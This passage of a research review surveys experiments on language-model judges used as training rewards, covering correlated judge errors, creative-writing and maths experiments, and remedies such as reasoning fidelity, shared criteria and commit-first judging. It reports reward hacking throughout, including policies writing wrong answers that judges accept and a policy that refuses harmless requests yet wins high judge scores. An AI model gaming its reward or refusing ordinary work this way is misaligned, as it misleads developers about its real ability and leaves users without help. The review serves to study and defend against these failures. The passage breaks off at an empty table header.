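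Whether frontier judges came from the same company made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for three Gemini models. Between frontier judges and small open-weight judges it was only 0.07, but the small judges were right on just 66% of the pairs they judged. Their errors were more independent partly because they made many errors that the stronger judges avoided.

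*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern when comparing models with people. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent votes. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Even so, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones, which also limits how much an ensemble of judges can help.

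Both experiments used fixed items. Training makes the problem worse if it steers the policy towards errors that several judges share. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) offers some evidence on when this happens. Wang trained small policies on school mathematics problems with Qwen judges that were not given the correct answers. A Llama judge then graded the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. A score of 0 means that the Llama judge accepted wrong answers no more often than before training, and a score of 1 means that it accepted all of them. Wrong answers accepted by the 1.5B Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies, while those accepted by the 3B and 7B judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36.

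The policies trained with the weakest judge therefore seem to have exploited errors specific to that judge, while those trained with stronger judges found errors that also fooled a judge from another family some of the time. The evidence is thin, because it involves few models and some of the answers counted as wrong for the 7B judge were correct. But if the pattern holds for larger models, improving the training judge would first remove the errors that a second judge could catch, and the remaining errors would increasingly be ones that both judges make. The refusing policy fits this pattern, since it emerged from training with a carefully trained judge and deceived two stronger ones.

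#### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

Some researchers measure reward hacking by the difference between two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family score the policy every 20 steps, and measures how far the training judge's score exceeds the stronger judge's. The paper states that the stronger judge is not ground truth, so a small difference doesn't rule out hacking. For example, the training judge and the reference judge both gave the refusing policy high marks, so the difference between their scores would have indicated little hacking.

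A developer learns more when two judges disagree than when they agree. If one judge's scores show a gain and another's show a loss on the same answers, at least one judge is wrong, and the developer knows to investigate. If both sets of scores show a gain, the policy has probably learned something that both judges reward. That rules out an error peculiar to the training judge, but the judges could be rewarding either better answers or a mistake they share. Agreement is stronger evidence of a real gain if the judges tend to make different errors, and weakest if one judge learned its reasoning from the other.

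Liu and colleagues collected no human ratings, so the evidence that the refusing policy got worse is their own inspection of its answers. That inspection is enough to show that this policy's gain was false, because refusing a harmless request is an obvious failure. It is less conclusive for the pairwise policy, which attempted the task in the published example. Some of the pairwise policy's answers may be better than the original Llama model's once the invented requirements and self-praise are removed, but measuring any improvement would require human ratings or exact checks on the remaining text.

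## Creative writing: the more accurate judge often trains the worse writer

In the story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, a judge's static accuracy predicted the quality of the trained policy as poorly as it had for Liu and colleagues.

### From Reddit votes to a trained writer

The stories come from LitBench, which pairs stories that two Reddit users wrote for the same prompt. The story with more votes counts as better. Raychev and colleagues trained the reference judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from Alibaba, on 21,000 pairs, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It picks a story without reasoning first, so it uses little enough compute to run often.

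The reference judge then labelled about 21,800 further pairs of human-written stories. The smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. Each small judge then chose between new stories while a policy with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters was trained with online DPO. Readers' votes therefore affect the policy through two models, and no reader voted on a story that a policy wrote.

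The small judges were either answer-only judges, which learned the verdict by supervised training, or reasoning judges, which learned by GRPO. The reasoning judges received a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, plus a bonus on pairs that the judge usually got right in both orders. The bonus had practically no effect, because it doubles the reward of every correct judgment in a group and GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the doubling. For example, rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become 2, 2, 0 and 0, but the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 either way.

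GRPO raised the accuracy of the 4B reasoning judge, measured by agreement with the reference judge, from 60.0% to 83.2%. When the 4B judge was trained to imitate the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B, its accuracy was only 64.7%. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at all five sizes.

### The ranking after policy training

In eight settings, Raychev and colleagues trained one policy with an answer-only judge and another with a reasoning judge of the same size. The reference judge compared the policies' stories every ten steps, up to about step 460, and these comparisons gave each version of a policy an Elo rating. The table shows the Elo lead of the best version from the answer-only run over the best version from the reasoning run. The last column converts this lead into the share of comparisons that the answer-only version should win.

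| Policy | Judge | Lead of answer-only run (Elo) | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

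The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, but only five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons. They don't measure how much the result would change if someone repeated the training, because each setting had one training run per judge.

Policies trained with reasoning judges also declined more, losing an average of 130 Elo points between their peak and last ratings, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. Some of this decline is probably an artefact, because the highest of about 47 noisy ratings tends to overstate a policy's strength. That alone would not explain why the decline was twice as large with reasoning judges, unless the ratings of those policies were also noisier.

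In one run, a 4B policy trained against a 4B reasoning judge gained 163 points in that judge's ratings between steps 320 and 460 but lost 301 in the reference judge's. The training judge would pick the later version's story over the earlier one's in about 72% of comparisons, and the reference judge would pick it in about 15%. Gao and colleagues had found the same divergence with scalar reward models.

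#### A less accurate version of the same judge

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with versions of the 4B reasoning judge saved at different points in its training. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. The two accuracies differ by only three points and the runs weren't repeated, so this shows that the most accurate version need not be the best reward, but not that stopping the judge's training early is generally a good idea.

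Their explanation for why accuracy can mislead starts from the DPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the better story than that of the worse one, relative to the starting model. The loss is $\ell_{\text{right}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta)$ if the judge labels the pair correctly and $\ell_{\text{wrong}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta \Delta)$ if it does not. The gradients differ by

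$$ \nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta \, \nabla \Delta. $$

The damage from a wrong label therefore depends on $\nabla \Delta$, which is different for every pair. The effects of scattered mistakes on the policy partly cancel, but mistakes that all favour, say, sentimental endings push the policy the same way each time. Accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, and it is measured on human-written stories instead of the policy's own. Raychev and colleagues had not saved the data needed to test whether this happened in their runs.

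### Larger judges and larger policies

Across the two kinds of judge, size predicted the policy's ratings better than static accuracy did. A 4B policy's five best ratings averaged 1467 with a 4B answer-only judge, 1513 with an 8B one and 1630 with a 14B one, so using a judge larger than the policy still helped. Ratings also rose with the size of reasoning judges, but less consistently, and the 8B judge (1488) did slightly better than the 14B judge (1437).

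Larger policies reached higher ratings with answer-only judges. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy also reached the highest peak, but it peaked around step 130 and then declined, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the two smallest near the end. A more capable policy may find the judge's weaknesses sooner. Whether extra parameters were better spent on the policy or the judge therefore depended on the kind of judge. An 8B policy with a 4B judge did better than a 4B policy with an 8B judge when the judges were answer-only (1645 against 1513), but worse when they reasoned (1402 against 1488).

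A smaller $\beta$, which lets the policy move further from the starting model, also helped in runs with an answer-only judge. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Raychev and colleagues didn't test smaller values, so the best setting may be even lower.

### A second opinion on the stories

All these ratings come from one reference judge, which could miss faults in the stories. With a 4B policy and a 4B judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only version began with the same line. This repetition would be obvious to a person who read twenty of the stories, but a judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect it.

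Raychev and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare the best versions from two settings, with 40 prompts for each.

| Setting | Answer-only wins implied by the reference judge's ratings | Wins according to Qwen3-235B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B policy, 4B judges | 69% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5–57.8% |
| 4B policy, 14B judges | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0–75.8% |
| Both | 75% | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 41.7–63.1% |

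Raychev and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the interval for the two settings combined includes 50%. If the reference judge's ratings had predicted the second judge's choices, the answer-only side would have won about 60 of the 80 comparisons, but it won 42. The ratings have wide margins of error, and the second judge worked from different instructions, but the reference judge probably exaggerates the advantage of the answer-only judges.

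No people rated the stories, so the experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that the judge that agrees best with a reference judge on fixed stories may not train the policy that the reference judge scores highest. It doesn't show whether readers would enjoy the answer-only policies' stories more.

### Why the two experiments on reasoning judges disagree

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, which had led to reward hacking for Liu and colleagues too. They could not have trained the judges to imitate their reference judge's reasoning, because the reference judge produces no written reasoning.

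This explains why reasoning judges had no advantage in the story experiment, but not why they did worse than answer-only judges. The reference judges probably contributed to that. In both experiments, the judges that usually did best reached their verdicts in the same way as the reference judge, which reasoned at length in Liu and colleagues' experiment and answered directly in Raychev and colleagues'. Those judges may therefore have shared more of the reference judge's mistakes.

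Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility. On unfamiliar stories, their trained judges may fall back on the preferences of the original Qwen3 models, and an answer-only judge may share more of those preferences with an answer-only reference judge than a reasoning judge does. Ratings of the same stories from a reference judge that reasons could test this. Qwen3-235B's ratings could not, because it also gave its verdicts without reasoning.

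The tasks also differ, since many general requests contain requirements that a judge can check one by one, whereas a story's appeal is harder to reason about. But reasoning did improve accuracy on the fixed pairs of stories, so the judges could evidently reason usefully about them. The use of pairwise verdicts is unlikely to explain the difference in results. When Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to compare pairs, as in the story experiment, the reasoning judge was again more accurate (94.8% against 90.0%), and again only the policy trained against it continued to receive high ratings from the reference judge.

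### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges pick the right answer for poor reasons. In its example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and uses bullet points; the other is a clinical remark about anxiety. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but it does so because of the bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write more lists instead of showing more sympathy.

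The experiment compared two judges that looked equally good. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark with detailed human reviews, RRM-32B was right on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%, and their scores on two other benchmarks were also within a point of each other. Each judge then supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy, which received +1 if the judge preferred its answer to a fixed reference answer and −1 otherwise. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's benchmark average kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

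To find the difference, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with a reference explanation. For HelpSteer3, Gemini had compiled that explanation from the human reviews. For the other benchmarks, it had seen only the correct label and written a justification. Among RRM-32B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 59% had reasons that did not match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both verdict and reasons are right:

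$$ \text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons}). $$

It is 30.6% for RRM-32B and 44.5% for Qwen3-14B.

In a check on 53 cases, Gemini's decisions matched those of human annotators well (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). This is evidence that Gemini can compare two explanations, but not that the reference explanation is the only good one. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can have valid reasons that the reference leaves out.

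#### Training on the reasons as well

Lai and colleagues then trained two groups of judges. They rewarded one group for every correct verdict, and the other only when gpt-oss-120b also found that the judge's reasons matched the reference explanation. Training on verdicts alone raised the 14B judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 but also increased its share of wrong reasons from 40% to 47%. This fits Raychev and colleagues' suspicion that their reasoning judges had learned to justify labels in ways that failed on new stories.

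Lai and colleagues then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. They report one average over eight benchmarks, which hides a difference between the five whose answers a program can check and the three that a model scores. The last two columns give a separate average for each group.

| Judge used for training | Accuracy | Correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Exact checks | Scored by a model |
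|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | – | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 57.0 | 69.5 |

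Every policy improved on the benchmarks that a model scores and got slightly worse on those with exact checks. The policies trained on users' chat requests, so their conversation may have improved despite the small loss in mathematics and programming, but all the evidence for any improvement over the starting policy comes from model judges. The case for training judges on their reasons is stronger, because in both columns and at both sizes those judges produced better policies than judges trained on verdicts.

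Lai and colleagues also correlated the judges' accuracy and fidelity on HelpSteer3 with the average performance of the policies. The correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for fidelity, but this gap depends heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the published figures for the other six judges give correlations of about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor, and it would have shown that RRM-32B was a poor choice, but accuracy was a reasonable guide to the other judges.

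### The same criteria for every answer

A judge that marks one answer at a time can also apply a different standard to each. It might reward a funny answer for its humour and a thorough one for its detail, and give both an 8, which doesn't show which answer is better. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having the judge write its criteria from the prompt alone, then apply them to every answer.

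They first tried this with Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, without training it. Using the same criteria for every answer to a prompt, rather than writing separate criteria for each, raised accuracy by 0.3 points on a benchmark with two answers per prompt, 1.0 point on one with four and 1.5 points on one with six. The three benchmarks differ in other ways, but it makes sense that the gain grows with the number of answers, since more answers give the standard more chances to shift. GRPO usually compares at least four answers per prompt.

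Hu and colleagues then trained a 4B judge with about 5,700 labelled pairs. For each prompt it wrote four sets of criteria, and with each set it marked the better and the worse answer twice, from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The reward for a set of criteria was the share of comparisons in which the better answer came out ahead,

$$ R = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{j,k} \mathbf{1}[s_j^{+} > s_k^{-}], $$

where $s_j^{+}$ and $s_k^{-}$ are the marks for the better and worse answers and $n = 2$. If the better answer gets 8 and 7 and the worse one 7.5 and 6.5, the better answer wins three of the four comparisons, and the criteria earn 0.75. This rewards criteria that lead to the right order reliably, and it needs no human marks for single answers.

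After 250 steps of GRPO training against the finished judge, a Qwen3-8B policy's score on the creative writing prompts of Arena-Hard-V2 rose from 14.4% to 49.1%. Training against a similar judge that used separate criteria for each answer, instead of shared ones, raised it to 39.9%, and training against CompassJudger, which has eight times as many parameters, raised it to 39.4%. On the hard prompts, the score rose from 9.8% to 18.2% with shared criteria and to 13.5% with separate ones. The finished judge's lead in each comparison is larger than the margin of error, which is about two points.

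The stories may not have improved that much. On the same creative writing prompts, a policy that refused to write anything had won about 90% of its comparisons. Hu and colleagues' much shorter training may have ended before their policy could find such a strategy, but they report no human ratings. Their result supports the claim that shared criteria make a more effective reward, but it is weaker evidence that the policy became a far better writer.

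### Ties within a group of answers

Even an accurate judge is of little use to GRPO if it gives most answers the same reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. In one of their examples, six of eight answers receive a reward of 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0, so 15 of the 28 possible pairs (54%) are tied. GRPO gives each of the six tied answers an advantage of +0.47, however much they differ in quality. The answer with 0 has the strongest influence on training, with an advantage of −2.56. If all eight had the same reward, the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

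Zhang and colleagues trained small policies on medical and scientific questions, with a list of criteria for each question. The judge gave each criterion either a true-or-false mark or a rating from 0 to 10. Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false marks in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject. They also led to a higher average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight where the judge was gpt-oss-20b.

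With that judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four combinations, so the less accurate form of judgment usually trained the better policy. The two accuracies are not quite comparable, because a rating one point off counts as 90% correct, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. Most of the gains were also small. The largest with gpt-oss-20b was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, did the scoring.

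Asking the judge to mark all criteria at once had the opposite effect. In the most extreme case, it raised the share of tied pairs from 26% to 64%, and the policy's scores fell from 0.516 to 0.494 on one science test and from 0.558 to 0.547 on the other. This usually made the verdicts less accurate too, so ties may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

Another of their experiments suggests that ties matter less than this. When gpt-oss-20b gave true-or-false verdicts without explanation, one policy's medical answers were tied in 69% of pairs, and in 39% of groups all the answers had the same reward. When it gave an explanation before each verdict, these figures fell to 35% and 6%. But the policy scored practically the same on both medical tests, with 0.262 and 0.323 without explanations and 0.261 and 0.321 with them. A developer who halves ties may therefore gain little if the new distinctions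 between answers are mostly noise.

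## Tasks with a checkable answer: the overrating measured exactly

Raychev and colleagues could check their judges only against another model's opinion, because a story has no answer key. With maths problems, researchers can hide the answer key from the judge, so that it sees only the problem and the policy's solution, much as it would see a prompt and a story. After the policy has trained on the judge's verdicts, they can use the key to count how many of the accepted answers are wrong.

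Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge's pass rate $p$, the share of all answers that it accepts, exceeds the accuracy by

$$ p - a = (1-a)f - am. $$

The overrating is the change in this difference during training. If the policy gets 20% of the problems right and the judge rejects no right answers, increasing $f$ from 60% to 90% raises the pass rate from 68% to 92%, even though the policy gets no more problems right. The difference can't exceed $1-a$, because the judge can't accept more wrong answers than the policy writes.

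### Wrong answers that look right

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) ran this test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, then judged them without the answer key. Zhou used DPO to train the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and ran the whole cycle twice. Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning and asked for short structured answers, which kept its accuracy near 20%. With reasoning on, the model solves more than 80% of similar problems.

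On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose 22 points, from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy did not improve (20.9% before training and 20.2% after). Zhou emphasises the final gap of 74 points between pass rate and accuracy, but 51 of those points were there before training. The judge overrated the gain from training by the other 23.

When the original, untrained model judged answers to 128 of the test problems, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it. This judge's weights were fixed, so the increase can't be due to the judge becoming more lenient as its weights changed. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, and the accepted ones were shorter than before, so longer answers don't explain the increase either.

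Without the answer key, a judge can easily end up grading whether a solution looks right, and a wrong solution may differ very little from a correct one. For example, a 7-billion-parameter judge in Wang's experiments accepted a wrong answer to a problem in which Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly calculated 8 pictures for Peter and 28 for Quincy, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Most accepted errors were less superficial. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang had a language model classify, 127 first went wrong in the plan of the solution, for instance by leaving out a step, and 54 in the arithmetic.

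A control run links the false gain to training on the judge's verdicts. That training raised the judge's pass rate by 14 points but left accuracy flat. When Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead, and changed nothing else, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the pass rate moved with it.

Much of the effect's size comes from suppressing reasoning, because a policy that is wrong 80% of the time gives the judge many wrong answers to accept. With reasoning on and an accuracy of 84%, the pass rate after training was only 9 points above accuracy, although the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. The effect also varies by chance. In five runs with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, accuracy barely changed, but the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. A developer who ran the test only once could therefore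 have seen no rise and concluded that the judge was safe.

### Three judges that must all agree

One defence is to use several judges and accept an answer only if they all accept it. Zhou had a larger Qwen model and models from three developers mark the 4B policy's answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
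| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma together | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the run in which the judges did best. Over three runs, the ensemble accepted 65% of the wrong answers after training.

The ensemble was strict enough to reject 36% of the right answers. It failed partly because its judges shared errors, as the frontier judges did in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. But even if the three had erred independently, the ensemble would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers, because each judge accepted so many on its own. Shared errors mattered more before training, when the ensemble accepted 44% of the wrong answers and independent judges would have accepted 24%.

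Using the ensemble as the reward did not help either. On the smaller set of 128 problems, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as one of the training judges, so it is not a fully independent check. Still, a policy trained to satisfy three judges at once evidently learns to write wrong answers that other judges accept too.

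### Having the judge answer first

Zhou first told the judge to solve the problem itself before marking, and to reject the answer if in doubt. It still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then had the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the policy's, and accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the policy's answer remained in view.

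A judge that answers independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the share of those problems that it gets wrong itself, which was about 7% for Qwen3-4B. The 71.9% false-positive rate is about ten times that limit, so the answer the judge was shown must have influenced its supposed recalculation.

The remedy requires the judge to write a full solution to every problem. In Zhou's experiments, a judge that only marked an answer could write up to 256 tokens. For the Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problem had its reasoning switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, and for programming tasks it could write more than 24,000. Zhou attributes the improvement to committing to an answer first, but where the judge also had more room to reason, that may account for part of it. Having the judge solve the problem without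 seeing the policy's answer worked equally well and would take less computation, because one solution could serve for the whole group of answers that GRPO compares.

Using the judge's blind solution as the training reward removed the false gain, but accuracy stayed flat. This reward accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs.

#### Where the remedy does not apply

Having a judge write its own solution first reduces overrating only if the judge can solve the task. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, then ran hidden tests. A judge with 1.7 billion parameters picked programs that passed 29% of the time, compared with 27% for programs chosen at random, and overstated the pass rate of its picks by 59 points. When it wrote its own solution first, the overstatement rose to 64 points because most of its solutions were wrong. For a judge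 with 8 billion parameters, writing a solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 points to 23.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) reports that, under further optimisation, the candidate answers converge on whatever the judge has committed to. This is an excellent defence if the judge is right, but on a task the judge could not solve, the remedy made the results worse in both runs.

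In effect, the developer has replaced the hidden answer key with the judge's answers. When the judge gets a problem wrong, the policy gets the full reward for giving the same wrong answer and no reward for solving the problem correctly. The remedy is therefore least useful when the policy has become better at the task than the judge, which is when developers most want a judge they can trust.

It also needs answers that a program can match. Two good stories written from the same prompt will share hardly any sentences, so a judge that has written its own story still has to decide whether the policy's is better. Writing an answer first did not protect GPT-4.1 from Liu and colleagues' pairwise policy either. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but has not tried it.

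A simpler defence is to raise the threshold for acceptance. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tests this on factual questions, where a model may decline to answer. At the default threshold, training taught the models 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but the models then withheld 20 to 44 known answers per 100 new questions. Models that were trained on random rejections and declined equally often withheld about as many known answers (26.6 per 100, compared with 25.5 for the strict judge). The strict judge therefore taught the models to decline more often, but hardly improved their choice of which questions to decline.

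### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In Zhou's main runs, the policy judged itself and was trained with DPO. Wang instead used GRPO and kept the judges fixed throughout training. Wang's policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. Wang paired them with eight judges from three developers, in 12 combinations. Each judge answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution was correct, without reasoning first, and the reward was calculated from the probabilities of the two words.

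Wang logged the judge's acceptance on 200 test problems for 11 of the 12 pairs, and acceptance rose in all 11. The table compares the start of training with step 150. The overrating is the rise in acceptance minus the change in accuracy.

| Policy | Judge | Accepted by the judge | Accuracy | Overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 56 points |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 42 points |
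| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 11 points |
| 0.5B | Llama 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 53 points |
| 0.5B | Llama 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 31 points |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 69 points |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 47 points |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 39 points |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 23 points |
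| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 12 points |
| 1.5B | Llama 3B | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 45 points |

Stopping these runs earlier would not have helped. No pair's average accuracy was more than 4 points above its starting value at any evaluation, and chance alone can produce a difference of about that size with 200 problems. For the same reason, a real gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

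Wang then repeated the training with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judge's reward caused that policy's missing gain. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9). It may not have been able to learn much in 150 steps from any reward, so its missing gain can't be confidently attributed to the judge.

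#### A gain that depends on how the policy is sampled

The answers the policies wrote during training did become more accurate for a while. With the 3B Qwen judge, the accuracy of the smaller policy's answers rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. A researcher who checked these answers against the key might have reported a real gain from the judge.

During training, the policy samples each token at random according to its probabilities. On the test problems, it took the most probable token every time. Wang tried both methods on the same test problems after 50 steps. Accuracy had risen by 13 points with random sampling, but by only 0.4 points when the policy took the most probable token. The policy had mostly learned to give the answer it was already most likely to give more often. Training on the key had the same effect early on, so the effect isn't a sign of reward hacking. Anyone who uses the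 policy with random sampling would get better answers, but the training had added no detectable ability to solve new problems.

### The judge's skill or its lead over the policy

Within each family in the table, the larger judge overrates less. This may be because it makes fewer mistakes or because it is further ahead of the policy it judges. Which explanation is right matters to a developer who trains a new model with an older one as judge. If the lead matters most, the judge will fail as the policy catches up, but it may remain useful for longer if its own skill matters more.

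Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Working at Google DeepMind, they used much larger models than Zhou and Wang did. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the problems were similar to those in a mathematics competition. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

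Training against the judge produced a real gain here. Accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6%, then fell while the reward kept rising. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy to criticise its own solutions for the judge, rewarding the critic when the judge rejected the solution. This raised the peak to 74.7% and kept accuracy near it for much longer. They had to limit the critic to 150 words because, in early runs without a limit, its critiques grew verbose and led the judge to reject almost everything.

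When Kenton and colleagues replaced the judge with a weaker one, the policy hacked it faster. This fits both explanations, because a weaker judge has both less skill and a smaller lead over the policy. To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment has to vary the policy as well.

Wang did so with two policies. He measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and its lead by

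$$ \text{lead} = \log\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}, $$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy before training. The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the smaller policy, and the 7B judge a lead of 1.49 over the larger one. If the lead were decisive, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, its false-positive rate had risen halfway from its starting value to 100% after about 26 steps, while the 7B judge's took about 90. The 7B judge had the smaller lead but the higher AUC (0.873, compared with 0.844). A second comparison that Wang had also chosen in advance pointed the same way.

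Over all 12 pairs, the evidence is weaker. How far the policy eventually fooled the judge correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and at −0.30 with the judge's lead. The 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so it just reaches zero. The corresponding interval for the speed of hacking also reaches zero.

The pairs contain less information than you would expect from their number. For a given policy, accuracy before training is constant, so the lead rises and falls with the judge's AUC, and both explanations rank the judges in the same order. Only a comparison between policies can distinguish the explanations, and there were only two policies. The pairs also share judges, so the intervals understate the true uncertainty.

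Wang hardly tested the situation that concerned Kenton and colleagues either. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It came from a different generation of Qwen models and solved 58.5% of the problems, close to the policy's 61%. The policy did not fool this judge sooner than it had fooled a judge of the policy's own size, but one pair so close in ability is weak evidence about a policy far ahead of its judge.

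Under both explanations, a developer should use the most skilful judge available. Size alone isn't enough to identify it, since judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters differed widely. By the end of training, the false-positive rate had risen by 37% of the gap between its starting value and 100% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo-2.

Zhou's and Wang's experiments, both reported in preprints, used small models and short runs. Zhou trained for at most 96 steps per round, and Wang for up to 250. Wang discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 performed all the computations and prepared the manuscript, which he then checked. The experiments give good evidence that, for these models, a judge without the answer key can give much higher scores while accuracy stays flat. The larger DeepMind experiment, also reported in a preprint, suggests that the lack of any real gain is less general than the overrating.

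### Agents that operate a computer

An agent that operates a computer produces a long series of screenshots and actions, from which a judge has to decide whether the agent completed the task. OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, has rules that inspect the result, for instance by checking the contents of a saved file. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with these rules throughout training. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained for 75 steps on tasks in the Chrome browser, a presentation program and the operating system. The judge and the rules both assessed every attempt, and the judge's verdict determined the reward.

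| Training reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise by the rules | Unconfirmed rise | Judge minus rules at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
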